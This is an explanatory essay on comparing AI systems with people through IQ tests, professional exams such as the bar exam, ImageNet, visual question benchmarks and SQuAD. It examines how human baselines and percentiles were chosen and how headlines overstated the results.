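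Journalists covered the finding in both years. In 2013, Physics Today's *Computer at MIT matches verbal reasoning ability of a 4-year-old*, a digest of a New Scientist report, limited the claim to verbal reasoning. TheJournal.ie's *One of the world's most advanced computers* presented the same result as a disappointment, calling the machine "only as smart as a four-year-old". ASU News' *Artificial intelligence not as smart as a 4-year-old* carried a reply from Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, who thought ConceptNet had done well on exactly the parts where one would expect a computer to excel. He also considered it counterproductive to compare machines with people by age at all.

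The paper set off a second round of coverage in 2015, when the software was more than three years old and its developers had already released a successor. BBC's *Intelligent Machines* ran the headline "AI had IQ of four-year-old child". The article explained that the researchers had modified the questions, quoted several of the system's odd answers and reported its below-average results for older ages, but it left out the abstract's denial. The Independent's *AI system found to be as clever as a young child* put the researchers' caution in the subheading but told readers that the system's language tools let it understand words as humans do. Yet when asked what a saw is used for, the system replied that an eye is used to see, because those tools had confused the noun "saw" with the past tense of "see".

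### Puzzle books and online workers

Other "IQ tests" for machines have had weaker norms or none. In *Solving Verbal Comprehension Questions in IQ Test by Knowledge-Powered Word Embedding* (2015), Wang, Gao and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from puzzle books for the general public, such as *The Times Book of IQ Tests*. The questions covered synonyms, antonyms, odd-one-out problems and two kinds of analogy. Their program identified each question's type and then applied a method for that type. They compared its results with those of 200 crowd workers on Mechanical Turk. According to Ohlsson and colleagues, the program's average share of correct answers equalled or exceeded theirs.

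MIT Technology Review reported the result under the headline *Deep Learning Machine Beats Humans in IQ Test*. The system had beaten the average score of 200 online workers on five types of question taken from books. Nobody had given these questions to a representative sample, so the result could not be converted into an IQ. The system was still an advance on earlier programs, since it outperformed three alternatives on the same questions. But it was not tested on anything like the "why" questions that ConceptNet did badly on, so the two studies cannot show whether one system was smarter than the other.

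Much simpler programs had also done well on such tests. Ohlsson and colleagues cite one from 2003 that scored around the human average of 100 or slightly higher on nine of twelve "IQ tests" from books and websites, though they doubt that anyone had normed those tests carefully. A program from the 1960s solved visual analogies about as well as high-school students. If performance on one test reflected general ability, AI would have reached a high-school level decades before it reached a preschool level.

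Feldman (2017) reported in *Study Ranks Google as Most Intelligent AI* that Chinese researchers had devised their own IQ measure for AI products and rated Google's technology almost level with a six-year-old.

### The IQ scores of language models

Today's published scores are for adult IQ tests, and most come from TrackingAI, a website that gives these tests to language models. It uses an online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the high-IQ society, which anyone can take. It also uses its own "offline test", which it keeps unpublished to reduce the chance that the questions end up in models' training data.

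Scores on the public and private tests can differ widely. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the private one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. On a bell curve, about one person in 120 scores above 136 and about one in seven above 116. Contamination is an obvious explanation for the gap, but the tests contain different questions, so the private one may simply be harder for models, or TrackingAI may convert its scores to IQs differently.

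Scores on both tests have since risen. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reported that Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT-5.4 Pro tied at 145 on the public test in April. *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), from the Taiwanese site ETtoday, reported that in July versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the private test and Claude Fable 5 scored 130. The best private score thus matched o3's score on the public test fifteen months earlier. Memorized answers to the Mensa Norway questions cannot explain a 20-point rise on unpublished ones, so the models did get much better at this kind of puzzle.

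Articles have used IQ scores to rank AI products and to claim that models are smarter than people. IBTimes UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro* ranked products by score, and Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* promised a list of "15+ AI Models That are Smarter Than You". *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), on the Chinese site Phoenix (凤凰网), declared GPT-5.6 smarter than 99% of humans and quoted a user who considered it artificial general intelligence already, but cautioned that IQ tests were not designed for language models. In September, *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), on the portal NetEase (网易), announced a maximum score of 151 that "crushed" 99.97% of humans.

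These percentages match what a bell curve gives for the scores, and anyone can calculate them without testing people. Some reports get the arithmetic wrong. Phoenix said about 1% of people reach 130, but the curve gives 2.3%. CryptoSlate said o3's score of 136 beat 98% of people, but the curve gives 99%.

Extreme scores are a bigger problem because little data supports them. About one person in 3,000 would score above 151, so a norming sample the size of the Wechsler preschool test's would contain, on average, less than one such person. A test also can't distinguish between models that reach its maximum score. A score of 136 on the private test means little unless we know which people took the same questions. ETtoday explained why TrackingAI keeps the questions secret, but didn't say where the human norms come from. It did warn that the puzzles measure abstract reasoning and pattern recognition,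 not factual accuracy, tool use, long tasks or real work.

### Do human norms apply to machines?

The case for giving machines human tests is mainly practical. Ohlsson and colleagues argue that few other tests offer so much data on human performance, and even fewer on young children's. Using an existing test spares AI researchers the expense of collecting norms for their own. The Wechsler test also comes with long lists of correct and incorrect answers for scoring. Its confidentiality makes contamination less likely, although it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions. Because the test covers several abilities, it can show where a system is weak. It showed that ConceptNet was weak on "why" questions, which the researchers considered a hard problem for AI.

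The main argument against giving machines IQ scores is that the test norms describe people. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, accuses the media of misleading the public by using IQ tests on AI while ignoring how it differs from humans. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make the technical case for ending the use of human tests to evaluate AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

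Their central concept is *measurement invariance*, which means that a test works the same way in different groups. Suppose a vocabulary question uses a word that is common in Britain but rare in America. A British and an American child with equal verbal ability would then have different chances of answering it, and the question would not be invariant. Formally, a test is invariant for a group *g* if

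F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here *X* is the test score, ξ (xi) is the underlying ability, *y* is a particular level of that ability, and *F* is the distribution of scores. Among people of equal ability, knowing someone's group should not help predict their score.

Nobody can observe the ability directly, so researchers look at how answers vary together. A common model treats the answer to question *i* as

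Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where αᵢ is a constant, εᵢ is noise and λᵢ, the *loading*, is how strongly the answer depends on the ability. If the loadings differ between two groups, equal scores may not reflect equal ability.

Sühr and colleagues demonstrate this with a personality test. One item, about whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so that trait explained 36% of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). When they gave GPT-4 the test 100 times, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained only about 6%, so the item was evidently not measuring the same thing in GPT-4 as in people.

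This is good evidence about one personality item and one older model, but it does not show that IQ questions fail in the same way. The method is also open to dispute because the researchers treated 100 runs of a single model as 100 people, which they acknowledge is debatable, and had to drop 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

ConceptNet's results suggest that the problem extends to IQ tests, although a single system cannot prove it. Children's verbal abilities tend to develop together, so a good vocabulary score is some evidence of good comprehension. ConceptNet scored well above average on vocabulary but well below average on comprehension, so an examiner who had seen only its vocabulary score would have badly overestimated how well it would answer "why" questions.

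The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Ohlsson and colleagues want to compare AI systems and find their weak spots, which only requires knowing which questions each system gets right. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, at least when the models were trained on the same data. Measurement invariance becomes essential when someone infers a human trait from the score, as in "as smart as a four-year-old" or "smarter than 99% of humans". Given sound norms, GPT-5.6's score of 136 would show that few people could solve as many of those puzzles, but not that the model can do the other things that people with an IQ of 136 can usually do.

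Sühr and colleagues would prefer tests designed and validated for AI, but those tests would be hard to norm. Test makers can draw a sample of four-year-olds because they know what the population is, but it is much less clear what a representative sample of AI models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of the same few, and new models appear so quickly that any norms could soon be out of date.

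## What did it mean when a model passed a professional exam?

When GPT-4 passed the bar exam in March 2023, it showed that it could answer legal exam questions well enough to meet the standard for a license. The claim that it beat 90% of test takers depended on comparing it with an unusually weak group. Professional exams, unlike IQ tests, have an official pass mark, so it is fairly easy to check whether a model passed. It is harder to tell how the model ranks among people or what else it can do.

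### The exam and the 297 points

Many American states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours over two days. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) describe in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* how they gave it to GPT-4 and to ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5:

| Section | What candidates do | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam | 200 multiple-choice questions in six hours | 200 | 157 | 116 |
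| Multistate Essay Exam | Six essays in three hours | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Multistate Performance Test | Two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo, in three hours | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | | 400 | 297 | 213 |

States set their bar exam pass marks between 260 and 273, so GPT-4 would have passed in all of them and ChatGPT in none. OpenAI's report gives GPT-4's score as 298. Two of the four researchers worked for Casetext, a legal AI company. LawNext reported that Casetext had just launched an assistant that ran on GPT-4, so the company stood to gain from a good result. But the team published the model's written answers and the marks, so outsiders could check them.

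The multiple-choice questions came from an official practice exam of real past questions, and the written tasks came from the July 2022 exam. ABA Journal simplified this to say that GPT-4 had taken all sections of the July 2022 exam. A program marked the multiple-choice answers. GPT-4 got 75.7% of them right, while students averaged 68%. Illinois Tech, where Katz teaches, called this "a 75 percent on the bar exam" in its press release and said it was good enough for the 90th percentile, confusing the score for one section with the rank for the whole exam.

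Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practicing attorney, marked the written answers. They compared each one with the "representative good answers" that state bars publish, discussed it and agreed on a mark out of six. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both written sections. The researchers sent samples of the answers to other lawyers, who gave marks at least as high. They had made the task a little easier by giving GPT-4 the parts of each question one at a time.

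In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, explains that official graders receive training and a detailed guide to each question, and first mark 30 essays blind to make sure they apply the same standard. Katz's team reported no such guide or training, and their marking was not blind. Nobody knows what marks the "good answers" received either, so an answer of similar quality can't be given a definite score.

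The published conversion to points follows a simple proportion, so 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, becomes 140 of the 200 written points. But in the real exam, examiners scale the written marks so that their average and spread match those of the multiple-choice section. The same essays could therefore have earned more or less than 140 points, depending on how well other candidates wrote.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

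The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the bar exam, does not publish percentiles. Katz's team gave one only in a footnote to their March 2023 draft, using a chart from "a recent exam administration" to estimate that GPT-4 approached the 90th percentile. OpenAI put "the top 10% of test takers" in the abstract and introduction of its technical report. Martínez checked the sources OpenAI cited for its percentiles on other exams and found no data on the bar exam in any of them.

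The chart was for the exam Illinois held in February 2019, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). Most law graduates first take the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. On the state's charts, the median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July, so a score of 298 ranks higher among the weaker February candidates.

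In the version of his paper published in March 2024, Martínez compared GPT-4 with three other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

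The July figures come from another Illinois chart. They still include some repeat takers, who make up about 23% of July candidates nationally. No chart covers first-time candidates alone, so Martínez estimated one by assuming that their scores follow a bell curve. Their average on the multiple-choice section is 143.8. Because examiners scale the written half to match, he doubled this to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam. He worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

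σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*

Here *x* is the pass mark, μ is the average score, and *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with the failing share of candidates below it. His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations above the average, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Of every 100 first-time candidates on his curve, 31 score below 270 and 62 score below GPT-4. So GPT-4 outscores 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%. The abstract of his paper gives 48%, which news reports repeated, but his results and tables also give 45%.

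The drop is steepest on the written sections because GPT-4 scored 140 points there, below the first-time candidates' average of 143.8. Its multiple-choice score had raised its total. The 15th percentile is probably a little too low, because Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone with fewer than 135 written points, and some people pass with lower written scores and strong multiple-choice results. The estimate also depends on the disputed marking. If the researchers gave GPT-4's written answers nine points too many, those answers would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th.

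### What was in dispute and what was not

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They considered it conservative because they had set aside GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither argument addresses the objection that February candidates are mostly people who have failed before. The July chart that Martínez used is from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic. Katz and Bommarito more convincingly pointed out that their draft was about the score and gave the percentile only in a footnote, though the press release from Katz's university emphasized the percentile much more.

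Both sides agreed that GPT-4 had passed. Martínez reran the multiple-choice section 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original score. With 157 points from that section, GPT-4 would have missed a pass mark of 270 only if it had scored below 113 out of 200 on the written section. By his estimates, about 19 in 20 first-time candidates score higher than that. The marking of the written answers would have to be very wrong for GPT-4 to have failed.

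Some reports of the correction went too far. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* cast doubt on whether GPT-4 had passed, and said that Martínez had replicated the full score of 297, although he had rerun only the multiple-choice half. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* questioned only the percentile.

Even a percentile based on the right group is less informative for the bar exam than for, say, a university admissions test. Bar candidates gain almost nothing by scoring above the pass mark, so their scores partly reflect when it made sense to stop studying. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares these candidates to recruits who have to run a mile in seven minutes and therefore don't train to run it faster.

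### Doctors, medical students and MIT

In June 2018, Babylon Health, a British company with a medical chatbot, announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions from the MRCGP, the final exam for trainee general practitioners (GPs). The average pass mark over five years was 72%. Babylon described the AI as "sitting the exam for the first time" in the announcement, which Scientific Computing World carried as *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors*. The AI had actually answered a set of diagnostic questions that Babylon put together from public samples and exam-preparation material.

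Forbes ran the headline "This AI Just Beat Human Doctors On A Clinical Exam", quoted in Stanford Medicine 25's *AI to Complement*, and Agence France-Presse reported the company's claim that its chatbot had scored higher than real doctors. But a pass mark is the lowest score that qualifies a doctor, and most doctors who pass score higher. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), by the company's own researchers, compared the AI with seven doctors on simulated patients. On average, the doctors included the right condition in their lists of possible diagnoses slightly more often than the AI did.

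The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, called the claims "dubious". According to MobiHealthNews, the College said Babylon's questions did not necessarily represent the range or standard of the real exam. Babylon's medical director replied that the questions had the same format as the exam, that the pass mark was the College's own, and that the company had never claimed an app could do a GP's job. The College's objection holds for the pass mark, because examiners set it for a particular paper, and 72% may be too low or too high for different questions.

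In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (2023), Kung, Cheatham and colleagues gave ChatGPT 350 public sample questions from the three exams that make up the US Medical Licensing Examination. After they excluded answers that were too vague to mark, its scores ranged from 52.4% to 75.0%, and the pass mark is around 60%. They described this as "at or near" the passing threshold, but many headlines reported it as a pass.

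A later study had a clearer result. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* tested both models on three past German medical licensing exams, which also have a pass mark of 60%. GPT-3.5 scored 58% overall and passed only one exam. GPT-4 scored 85% and passed all three. Students averaged 76%.

*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, which appeared in June 2023, drew on 4,550 questions from MIT's problem sets and exams. It reported that GPT-4, with the right prompts, got a perfect score on a test set that left out questions with images. Three MIT students found that some of the test questions lacked information needed to solve them, so GPT-4 could not have legitimately scored 100%. Some prompts included worked examples almost identical to the question. GPT-4 also marked its own answers against the official solutions, and whenever GPT-4 judged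 an answer wrong, the system tried again with another prompt. The paper's authors soon withdrew it, but their notice cited a lack of permission to release the data and did not mention the scoring.

### Why a pass tells us more about a person

The bar exam tests only a small part of what a lawyer does, but examiners can assume a good deal about the candidates. As Katz and colleagues note, a typical candidate has spent at least seven years at college and law school, and many states also require a separate exam in professional responsibility. Someone who has learned enough law to pass has usually also learned to read a case, follow instructions and notice when a fact is missing. Language models learn differently, so they may have the knowledge without these skills.

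Martínez gives several reasons why the exam is an even weaker guide to a model's ability as a lawyer. It covers general law, which does not match the rules of any one state. Multiple-choice questions don't resemble legal work. People take the exam without books, but a model trained on a huge amount of legal text is in effect taking it open-book.

GPT-4 answered three-quarters of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly but did poorly on a task closer to legal practice. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of large models, includes a test in which a model reads a passage from a judicial opinion and a source it cites. The model must decide whether the source supports the passage directly, supports it indirectly or contradicts it, as lawyers do whenever they check a citation. GPT-4 scored 0.41, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.3.

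A model's pass can also be misleading if the exam questions were in its training data, so Katz's team asked OpenAI to check. OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters, and searched the training data for them. It found no matches for the bar exam. The appendix of OpenAI's technical report lists this result, although *Caveat Lector* (2024) complains that OpenAI's documentation does not show whether it checked the bar exam.

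Two other objections are harder to dismiss. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot verify the result because they cannot search the training data. The method can also miss a question that is worded slightly differently, as OpenAI acknowledges, and it doesn't look for the answers.

Contamination does not always raise a score. OpenAI found that 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, had appeared in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 answered 64% of those questions correctly and 84% of the others, so excluding the ones it had seen raised its estimated score from 163 to 169. The excluded questions may have been harder.

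Models can also make different mistakes from people, which a total score doesn't show. Katz's team had GPT-4 rank its answers to the multiple-choice questions. On torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, it chose the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 71% for students. It ranked the right answer last of the four another 14% of the time, more often than it ranked it second. On contracts, it ranked the right answer first or second 97% of the time. The exam gives no credit for either a near miss or a complete misunderstanding, but the difference would matter to a client. GPT-4's mistakes in the written answers looked more like people's. One of its worst answers was on the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult piece of property law that many students also get wrong.

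### Exam results in 2025 and 2026

Models now pass many professional exams, and the multiple-choice section of the bar exam has become a routine test for developers. *Thomson* uses 608 questions from it as one benchmark among several. *Performance evaluation of GPT-4o on South Korean national exams* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on a licensing exam for energy engineers. The model averaged 80.6 points, above the pass mark of 60, and passed on all five attempts. The study contrasts this 100% pass rate with the 29% rate for people, but five attempts by one model are not comparable to the results of a whole group of candidates.

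Question format affects how hard an exam is. Some questions on the Japanese bar exam ask candidates to judge several statements and give credit only for the right combination of answers. A popular dataset splits these questions into separate true-or-false items, which makes them much easier. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would get a four-statement question right only about 66% of the time, if its errors were independent. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports a pass in the original format.

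Written answers have been a harder test. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) tested three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, on the exam's writing task. Legal experts gave the answers an average of 25.6 out of 100 and rated 9.0% of them adequate, 5.3% good and none excellent. o3 averaged about 30, but when it was given no worked examples or statutes, its marks ranged from 11 in civil law to 51 in constitutional law. Giving Claude 3 Opus the relevant statutes raised its average from 30 to 37, so missing knowledge explains only part of the low marks.

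These models were well behind the best available when the study appeared in April 2026, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do far better. To find out, researchers would again need qualified people to mark the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, concludes that human examiners are still essential where marks depend on the quality of an argument.

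### Did the exams predict better work?

A defender of the headlines could say that the exams gave an early and accurate warning. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022), Bommarito and Katz reported that GPT-3.5 trailed people by about 17 percentage points on the multiple-choice section. They predicted that a model could pass it within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so in about three months. AI systems have since become much better at professional work, so people who dismissed the 2023 result as memorization were wrong about where the technology was heading.

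The Performance Test is the best evidence that GPT-4's improvement over ChatGPT was not limited to recalling facts, because it is the section most like a lawyer's job. Candidates get a file of facts and a small library of legal sources, some of which may contradict real law, and must use only those. Katz's team expected GPT-4 to find this harder than the essays, but GPT-4 earned the same average mark on both, and ChatGPT did much worse. This result depends on the same informal marking as the essays.

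The exams were a poor guide to how much better models had become at any particular task. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on the bar exam, up from about the 10th for GPT-3.5. It also reported that GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on two high-school English exams and the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Martínez cites a study in which GPT-4 got below-average grades on law school exams.

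In 2023, someone could have learned a lot from models' bar exam results about whether legal AI would improve. The results were much less useful to a law firm deciding whether to trust a model's memo. The firm would have needed to test the model on memos. Katz and colleagues, who were among the optimists, described GPT-4 as the "force multiplier" that law had long been waiting for, but they still recommended that a person check its work.

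## Which people was the machine compared with?

Martínez could recalculate GPT-4's rank on the bar exam because thousands of people take the exam every year. Most AI tests have no such group, so researchers have to recruit people themselves. They have often used a few colleagues, or online workers who earn cents per answer, and headline writers have then described these people only as "humans".

### Image recognition: one person's 5.1%

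ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which online workers sorted into categories. Starting in 2010, researchers competed every year on a subset with 1,000 categories, including "hatchet", "geyser" and about 120 breeds of dog. A program made five guesses per photo, and its *top-5 error* was the share of photos for which all five were wrong. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winners' error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014.

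In February 2015, Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94%, compared with 5.1% for humans, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), and put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in the subtitle. VentureBeat's *Microsoft researchers say their newest deep learning system beats humans and Google* gave both error rates. Google announced a similar result within days. Johnson (2015), in *Microsoft, Google Beat Humans at Image Recognition*, added image recognition to chess, poker and Jeopardy as skills at which computers had beaten humans.

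The 5.1% was the error rate of one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford and the main annotator for *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). After practicing on 500 photos, he labeled 1,500 randomly chosen test photos and got about 76 wrong. He used a web page he had written, which listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures each. Labeling took about a minute per photo, though an unfamiliar dog or bird could take several.

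A second annotator practiced on only 100 photos, labeled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. The researchers also worked out how often at least one of the two was right on the 204 photos that both had labeled. These figures give three possible dates for the moment when machines overtook people:

| Human baseline | Photos | Human error | When the contest's winner had a lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 258 | 12.0% | By 2014 |
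| First annotator | 1,500 | 5.1% | 2015 |
| Either annotator right | 204 | 2.4% | 2017 |

The last baseline favors people, since two annotators had ten guesses between them. But Microsoft's 4.94% also came from a combined effort, by six neural networks. Its best single network had an error of 5.71% on the contest's validation photos, worse than Karpathy's 5.1%.

Even the committee's error rate of 4.94% was only slightly below Karpathy's 5.1%, a difference of about two photos in 1,500. The 95% Wilson interval for Karpathy's error rate runs from 4.1% to 6.3%, so a different set of 1,500 photos could easily have put him ahead.

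Karpathy's mistakes also had little to do with eyesight. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of them to fine distinctions, mostly between kinds of animal, and another 24% to his not realizing that the right category was on the list. Google's GoogLeNet, the program they compared him with, had trouble with small or thin objects and with filtered photos. None of Karpathy's errors involved small or thin objects, and only one involved a filtered photo. The Microsoft researchers, who knew this analysis, wrote that their result did not show machines to be better than people at recognizing objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

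In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with five people and much more preparation. The five trained on up to 3,000 photos with immediate feedback, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog show judge. Each then labeled 1,000 photos from the original collection and 1,000 from a newer one that other researchers had built by the same method.

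Shankar and colleagues also changed the scoring, allowing one guess and accepting any label that reviewers had judged correct. About 18% of the original photos have more than one correct label. One photo officially labeled "picket fence" shows a wedding party in front of the fence, so "gown" is also correct. The top-5 rule makes up for this by allowing extra guesses, but it also lets a program that recognizes a turtle name all five kinds of turtle.

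| Labeler or model | Original photos | Newer photos |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person on the original photos | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Lowest-scoring person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Best model, trained on a billion extra images | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50, a 2015 design | 84.2% | 75.7% |

All five people outscored the models of early 2015 by 3 to 9 percentage points. The best model of 2020 beat two of the five on the original photos but lost to all five on the newer ones. On the 590 object categories, which don't require knowledge of dog breeds, the best person scored above 99% on both sets of photos.

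All five labelers co-wrote the study, and three of them had reviewed the test photos before. Those three avoided the photos for six months to forget them. Memory probably doesn't explain the result, because the highest scorer on the original photos was one of the two labelers who had never seen them.

The contest's organizers retired the classification track in 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* still gives the error of "a trained human" as about 5%, without mentioning that the figure came from one person's results on 1,500 photos.

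### Questions about pictures in 2026

Newer models answer questions about a picture, such as whether the cup is to the left of the plate. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of this ability. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and 28 of the 101 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. One paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and one gave the screen resolution.

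To find out how much such details matter, Kang and colleagues took 960 questions from ten of these tests and reduced each to two possible answers, so that guessing would score 50%. They then varied how long people saw the picture and whether they read the question first. People who see a picture for 80 milliseconds get the gist of the scene but have no time to move their eyes.

| Picture shown for | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
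|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7% |
| As long as the person wants | After the picture | 75.8% |
| As long as the person wants | Before the picture | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse, but only 6 beat people who knew the question and could take their time. A developer could therefore describe the same results from seven of the models as "better than humans" or "worse than humans", depending on which group it used for comparison. In a follow-up with the tests' original two to five options, the gap between the best and worst conditions was slightly larger, so the two-answer format did not cause the effect.

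The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 93.5%, more than 12 points above people in the condition that suited them best. The human scores may be too low because participants couldn't zoom in. On V\*, a test about tiny details in large pictures, they scored only 60.6%, while the test's makers had reported 98.95% for people. Published human scores exist for three of the ten tests, and substituting all three would raise the human average to only about 86%. This is a rough estimate, because the published scores come from the full tests in their original formats and two other detail-heavy tests are left uncorrected. A correction of this size would not erase the model's lead, but it would have erased Microsoft's in 2015.

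Kang and colleagues recommend the fourth condition as the standard because it is closest to how models take the tests and participants agreed most under it. They warn against treating it as the limit of what people can do. Of the questions that most people failed but strong models got right, 76% came from three tests with fine detail, where a fixed-size screen may have hidden the answer.

### Reading: 24 seconds and six cents

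In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft each announced a program that had outscored people on SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford. Alibaba's own site, Alizila, reported the news in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*. Fortune ran Bloomberg's story as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018).

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the *SQuAD* test from 536 Wikipedia articles. Online workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted each answer in the text. Because every answer is a piece of the paragraph, a program only has to find where it starts and ends. For example, a program asked what causes precipitation to fall should pick out the word "gravity".

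The test has two scores. *Exact match* is the share of answers that are identical to one of the workers' answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (P), the share of words in the given answer that belong there, with recall (R), the share of words in the expected answer that the given one includes:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the expected answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and someone answers "monsoon trough". Both words appear in the expected answer, so precision is 1. The expected answer has four words, ignoring "the", and the response includes two of them, so recall is 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, while exact match is zero.

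Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated the human score from answers that workers had already given as a check on the questions, without having anyone sit the test. At least two additional workers had answered each question, at a suggested speed of five questions in two minutes and for $9 an hour, or 24 seconds and six cents per question. The researchers treated the second answer to each question as "the human" and marked it against the other workers' answers. Most mismatches were about where a phrase should end, and few were real disagreements.

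This method put people at a disadvantage. A program's answer could match any of the workers' answers, usually three. The human answer was one of those three, so it could match only the other two. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes a question about the location of the Scottish Parliament, which one worker answered with "Edinburgh" and two others with "Scottish Parliament building". The vague question lowered the human score. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist quoted by Full Fact, said the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not to measure people's abilities.

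The announcements depended on small differences in the exact-match score. Feldman (2018), in *AI Software Outperforms Humans on Reading Comprehension Test*, reports scores of 82.44 for Alibaba, 82.65 for Microsoft and 82.304 for people, and calls the margin slim. The hidden test set had about 9,500 questions, so Alibaba led by about 13 questions. People were still ahead on F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap the correct one, with a score of 91.2. Programs did not pass that score until September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

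People who tried harder scored higher than the online workers. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020), the researchers themselves answered about 1,000 SQuAD questions, after practicing on 500 others and checking their answers. Their F1 score was 95.1, about four points higher than the workers' score. The best program they tested, XLNet from 2019, also scored 95.1. By this baseline, machines matched people more than a year after the headlines said they had.

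Miller and colleagues then used the same method to collect new questions about Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. XLNet still matched people on the new Wikipedia questions, so it had not just adapted to the old test. On the Amazon reviews, people scored 92.1 and XLNet 81.7. Across more than 100 programs, the average F1 on news was 3.8 points lower than expected from SQuAD, and it was 14.0 points lower on Reddit and 17.4 lower on Amazon. People lost at most 3.0 points. The researchers could not explain the drop by the type of answer or the reasoning the questions required. The programs had learned to read Wikipedia, which is much narrower than "reading" as the headlines used the word.

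Other researchers had already shown that the skill could be shallow. In their 2017 experiment, which Miller and colleagues cite, they added a misleading sentence to each paragraph. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in a certain Super Bowl. The program correctly answered John Elway, but after the researchers added a sentence about a "Jeff Dean" in a similar-sounding game, it answered Jeff Dean. Across 16 programs, the average F1 fell from 75 to 36, while people's scores fell far less.

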